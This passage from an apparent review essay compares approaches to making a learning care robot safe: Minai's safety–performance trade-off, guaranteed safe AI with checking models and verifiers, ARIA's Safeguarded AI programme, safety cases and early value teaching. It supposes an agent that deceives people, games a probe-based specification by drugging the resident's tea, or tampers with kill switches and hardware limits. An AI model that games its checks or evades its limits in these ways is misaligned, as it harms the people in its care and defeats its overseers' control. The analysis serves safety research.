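Minai also describes a trade-off between safety attributes, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, and performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning. He says that a robot attendant in a nursing home would need all of these performance attributes to be useful. But an agent that can make its own plans can also plan to deceive people, and lifelong learning could erase what he calls its "factory settings" for good behaviour. He concludes that making an agent useful requires giving up some safety.

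This trade-off is less strict than he suggests, because an agent can be capable of harm without being inclined to do it. A carer who is clever enough to notice the first signs of a stroke is also clever enough to hide her own mistakes, but it doesn't follow that the best carers are the least honest. His argument is strongest for lifelong learning, since ordinary learning can weaken constraints that nobody meant to change.

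"Almost always" also needs a number before anyone can judge whether it is good enough. If the home robot makes 500 decisions a day that affect the resident, and 99.99 per cent are acceptable, it will do something unacceptable about once every 20 days. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the failures are, since spilling her tea matters far less than dropping her. Minai gives no figures. He suggests building in features that the agent can't change, to limit misbehaviour or expose it early, but he dismisses kill switches as futile without explaining why other permanent features would work better.

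### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make the opposite case. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that an AI system is safe, as the makers of aircraft do, and that tests alone cannot provide enough evidence. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is.
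2. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the model.

The world model in this scheme is a tool for checking the agent and doesn't have to be the model the agent plans with. Calling it the checking model helps distinguish the two.

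A safety specification also differs from an ordinary reward function because the system must be able to satisfy it completely. If the home robot has to keep the chance of knocking the resident over below one in a million per day, it gains nothing by lowering that chance further. This makes it less likely to search for strange plans that score well under a faulty measure, but the specification still needs to be accurate.

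A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the checking model. Suppose a verifier proves that the robot will stay within the specification for $n$ steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The robot will then stay within the specification in the real flat with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With one step a minute and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this is about 99.9 per cent for a day but only 59 per cent for a year. To promise 99 per cent for a year, the makers would need a model that was wrong less than once in about 50 million steps. The true chance could be much higher, since many errors in the model would do no harm, but the makers couldn't claim that without knowing which errors matter. They also need some way to estimate $\varepsilon$ in situations that haven't come up yet.

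### Why a self-organised model is a poor checking model

Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit the checking model, or at least its relevant parts, or to monitor it while the system runs. The makers might try to use the robot's own model for checking because it already predicts the flat well, but it would need to meet the same requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues rank checking models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can read is at level 1, just above having no model. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that it follows from the laws of physics.

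A self-organised model that nobody has deciphered belongs at level 1. The makers would need a probe to state a specification such as "the resident is never in distress" in the model's terms. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications written in logic that use trained networks to connect some of the words to physical states. But a proof that uses a probe guarantees only that the probe's score will stay low, which the agent could also achieve by putting sleeping tablets in the resident's tea.

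In reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This answers the objection about accuracy well, but it doesn't help with a self-organised agent, because the agent can succeed with an accurate model that people can't read. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when a model has to describe human behaviour.

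There are two ways to reduce the conflict. One is to make the agent's model more readable. Designers could favour models that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error. This would discourage nameless mixtures such as agent C's first number, but it would also make the model less self-organised and might remove useful distinctions that people have no words for.

The other approach is to build a separate checking model and leave the robot's model alone. Dalrymple and colleagues allow any kind of agent, even one that nobody can interpret, as long as the verifier can show that its behaviour or its individual outputs meet the specification. The robot could propose a plan using concepts that nobody understands, and the verifier would check the resulting motor commands against the makers' model. This adds a model of consequences to Jilk's governor, so it could in principle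 distinguish blood pressure medicine from a second dose of sleeping pills.

The separate model would have to contain everything relevant to harm, which the makers couldn't fully describe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The checking model covers the layout of homes, household tasks and the robot's own constraints, with no mention of the human body. It would need to represent the body to predict whether lifting a frail woman will hurt her. A strict verifier would also have to reject any plan that the model didn't cover, so the robot's own learning would be useful only within what its makers had already described.

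### Limits that refer to no learned concept

For some promises, the checking model can be very simple or unnecessary. Level 5 on the scale covers specifications that hold in every possible world, so nobody needs a model to check them. A cap on the robot's speed is close to this. If $v$ is the speed its learned controller requests, the last piece of software before the wheels could send them

$$v_{\text{out}} = \max(-0.3,\, \min(v,\, 0.3)),$$

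in metres per second. Whatever the robot has learned, the result is between −0.3 and 0.3. A robot weighing 40 kilograms has 1.8 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen 18 centimetres. The proof about the formula takes one line, but it also assumes that the wheels obey their commands, so the makers need reliable hardware.

They can give a similar guarantee about collisions without predicting what the resident will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all. Suppose the resident can move in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second and the robot takes half a second to stop. In that time she can cover 0.75 metres and the robot at most 0.15. If the robot brakes whenever its laser scanner detects anything closer than 0.9 metres, it will stop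 before they touch. The rule treats her the same as a chair, so it doesn't depend on a concept of a person.

But a robot that follows this rule can't help her out of the bath. The makers could let it approach when she wants help, but then the rule would depend on a learned concept again. They could instead allow contact at very low force. The rule would still refer only to sensor readings, but it would prevent the robot from lifting her.

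Dalrymple and colleagues list other limits that don't require complex specifications, including hardware that works only in a certain area, stops after a set time or has a remote kill switch. These could keep the robot inside the flat or shut it down if it missed an inspection. They are worth having because further learning can't weaken them unless the robot finds a way to tamper with them. But a robot that stood in the hallway while the resident lay injured would satisfy all these limits. The easiest guarantees to give about a self-organised agent concern what it won't do, whereas being friendly also requires it to notice when someone needs help.

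### The programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on such guarantees since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme's aims included showing that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and building agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

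Both plans have changed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a strand of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for the purpose, because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with provably secure software. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and similar infrastructure. Robots in human environments appear only in a long list of possible applications, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

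For now, the programme is mostly trying to guarantee software that AI helps to write, rather than the behaviour of a general AI agent. This could still help the home robot's makers. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, they could redo the proof after every change to the program, which would answer one of Jilk's practical objections. Ammann also describes control systems in which engineers certify a main controller, a monitor and a simpler backup as a whole. The home robot could learn freely in its main controller and switch to the backup whenever its readings no longer fitted the checking model. But the backup would need a safe action for every such moment, and stopping isn't safe if the robot is halfway through lifting someone.

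Deciding what to prove doesn't get easier when proofs take less work. Ammann expects that as proof becomes automatic, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine these most carefully. For the home robot, these include the definition of harm.

### Safety cases and better odds

Without a guarantee, the makers can still present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable in the setting where people will use it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, without requiring proofs.

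Tests are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A self-driving car would have to cover about three million miles without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below one in a million miles under the same conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles without a failure would mean the rate is probably below that level, but a car with a rate of exactly one in a million would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without failing. With the same 95 per cent confidence, showing that home robots cause fewer than one death per 10,000 years of use would take about 30,000 years of use without a death, or 1,000 robots working for 30 years.

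Self-organisation further weakens the evidence from tests. Two robots of the same design may form different concepts, so testing one provides less evidence about the other, and each keeps changing after its test.

A safety case can also use the robot's structure. If a camera and a pressure-sensitive floor each miss one fall in 100, and they miss falls independently, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if both feed a world model that classifies a silent fall as a nap, they will fail together, and multiplying their error rates will make the robot look much safer than it is. A separate alarm wired directly to the floor would avoid this shared failure because it wouldn't depend on the robot's concepts.

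The most modest aim is to make good behaviour more likely without claiming to know how likely it is. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt stated this aim in the title of their 2012 article, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (*Journal of Evolution and Technology*). Jilk also accepts that careful design can make good behaviour more likely.

Bieger and colleagues would do it through education. They expect an AGI to begin with little knowledge and few skills, like a baby, so its developers could teach it peaceful ways of achieving goals and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with. Minai similarly recommends teaching values in stages from the beginning. The usual approach is to train a capable system first and correct it later, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

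This advice suits a robot that learns mainly by acting, because its makers can influence its concepts as it forms them. It fits less well with a robot built on a language model, which has already absorbed a lot of human knowledge before it enters the flat. Neither paper reports an experiment on whether early teaching works better. The makers could run one by raising two groups of robots differently and comparing how often they hurt or neglect people in supervised trials. The trials would show which upbringing better prevented common mistakes, but they would reveal little about rare disasters. Even if one method halved the risk of such disasters, the makers still wouldn't know whether the remaining risk was low enough to leave the robot alone with people.
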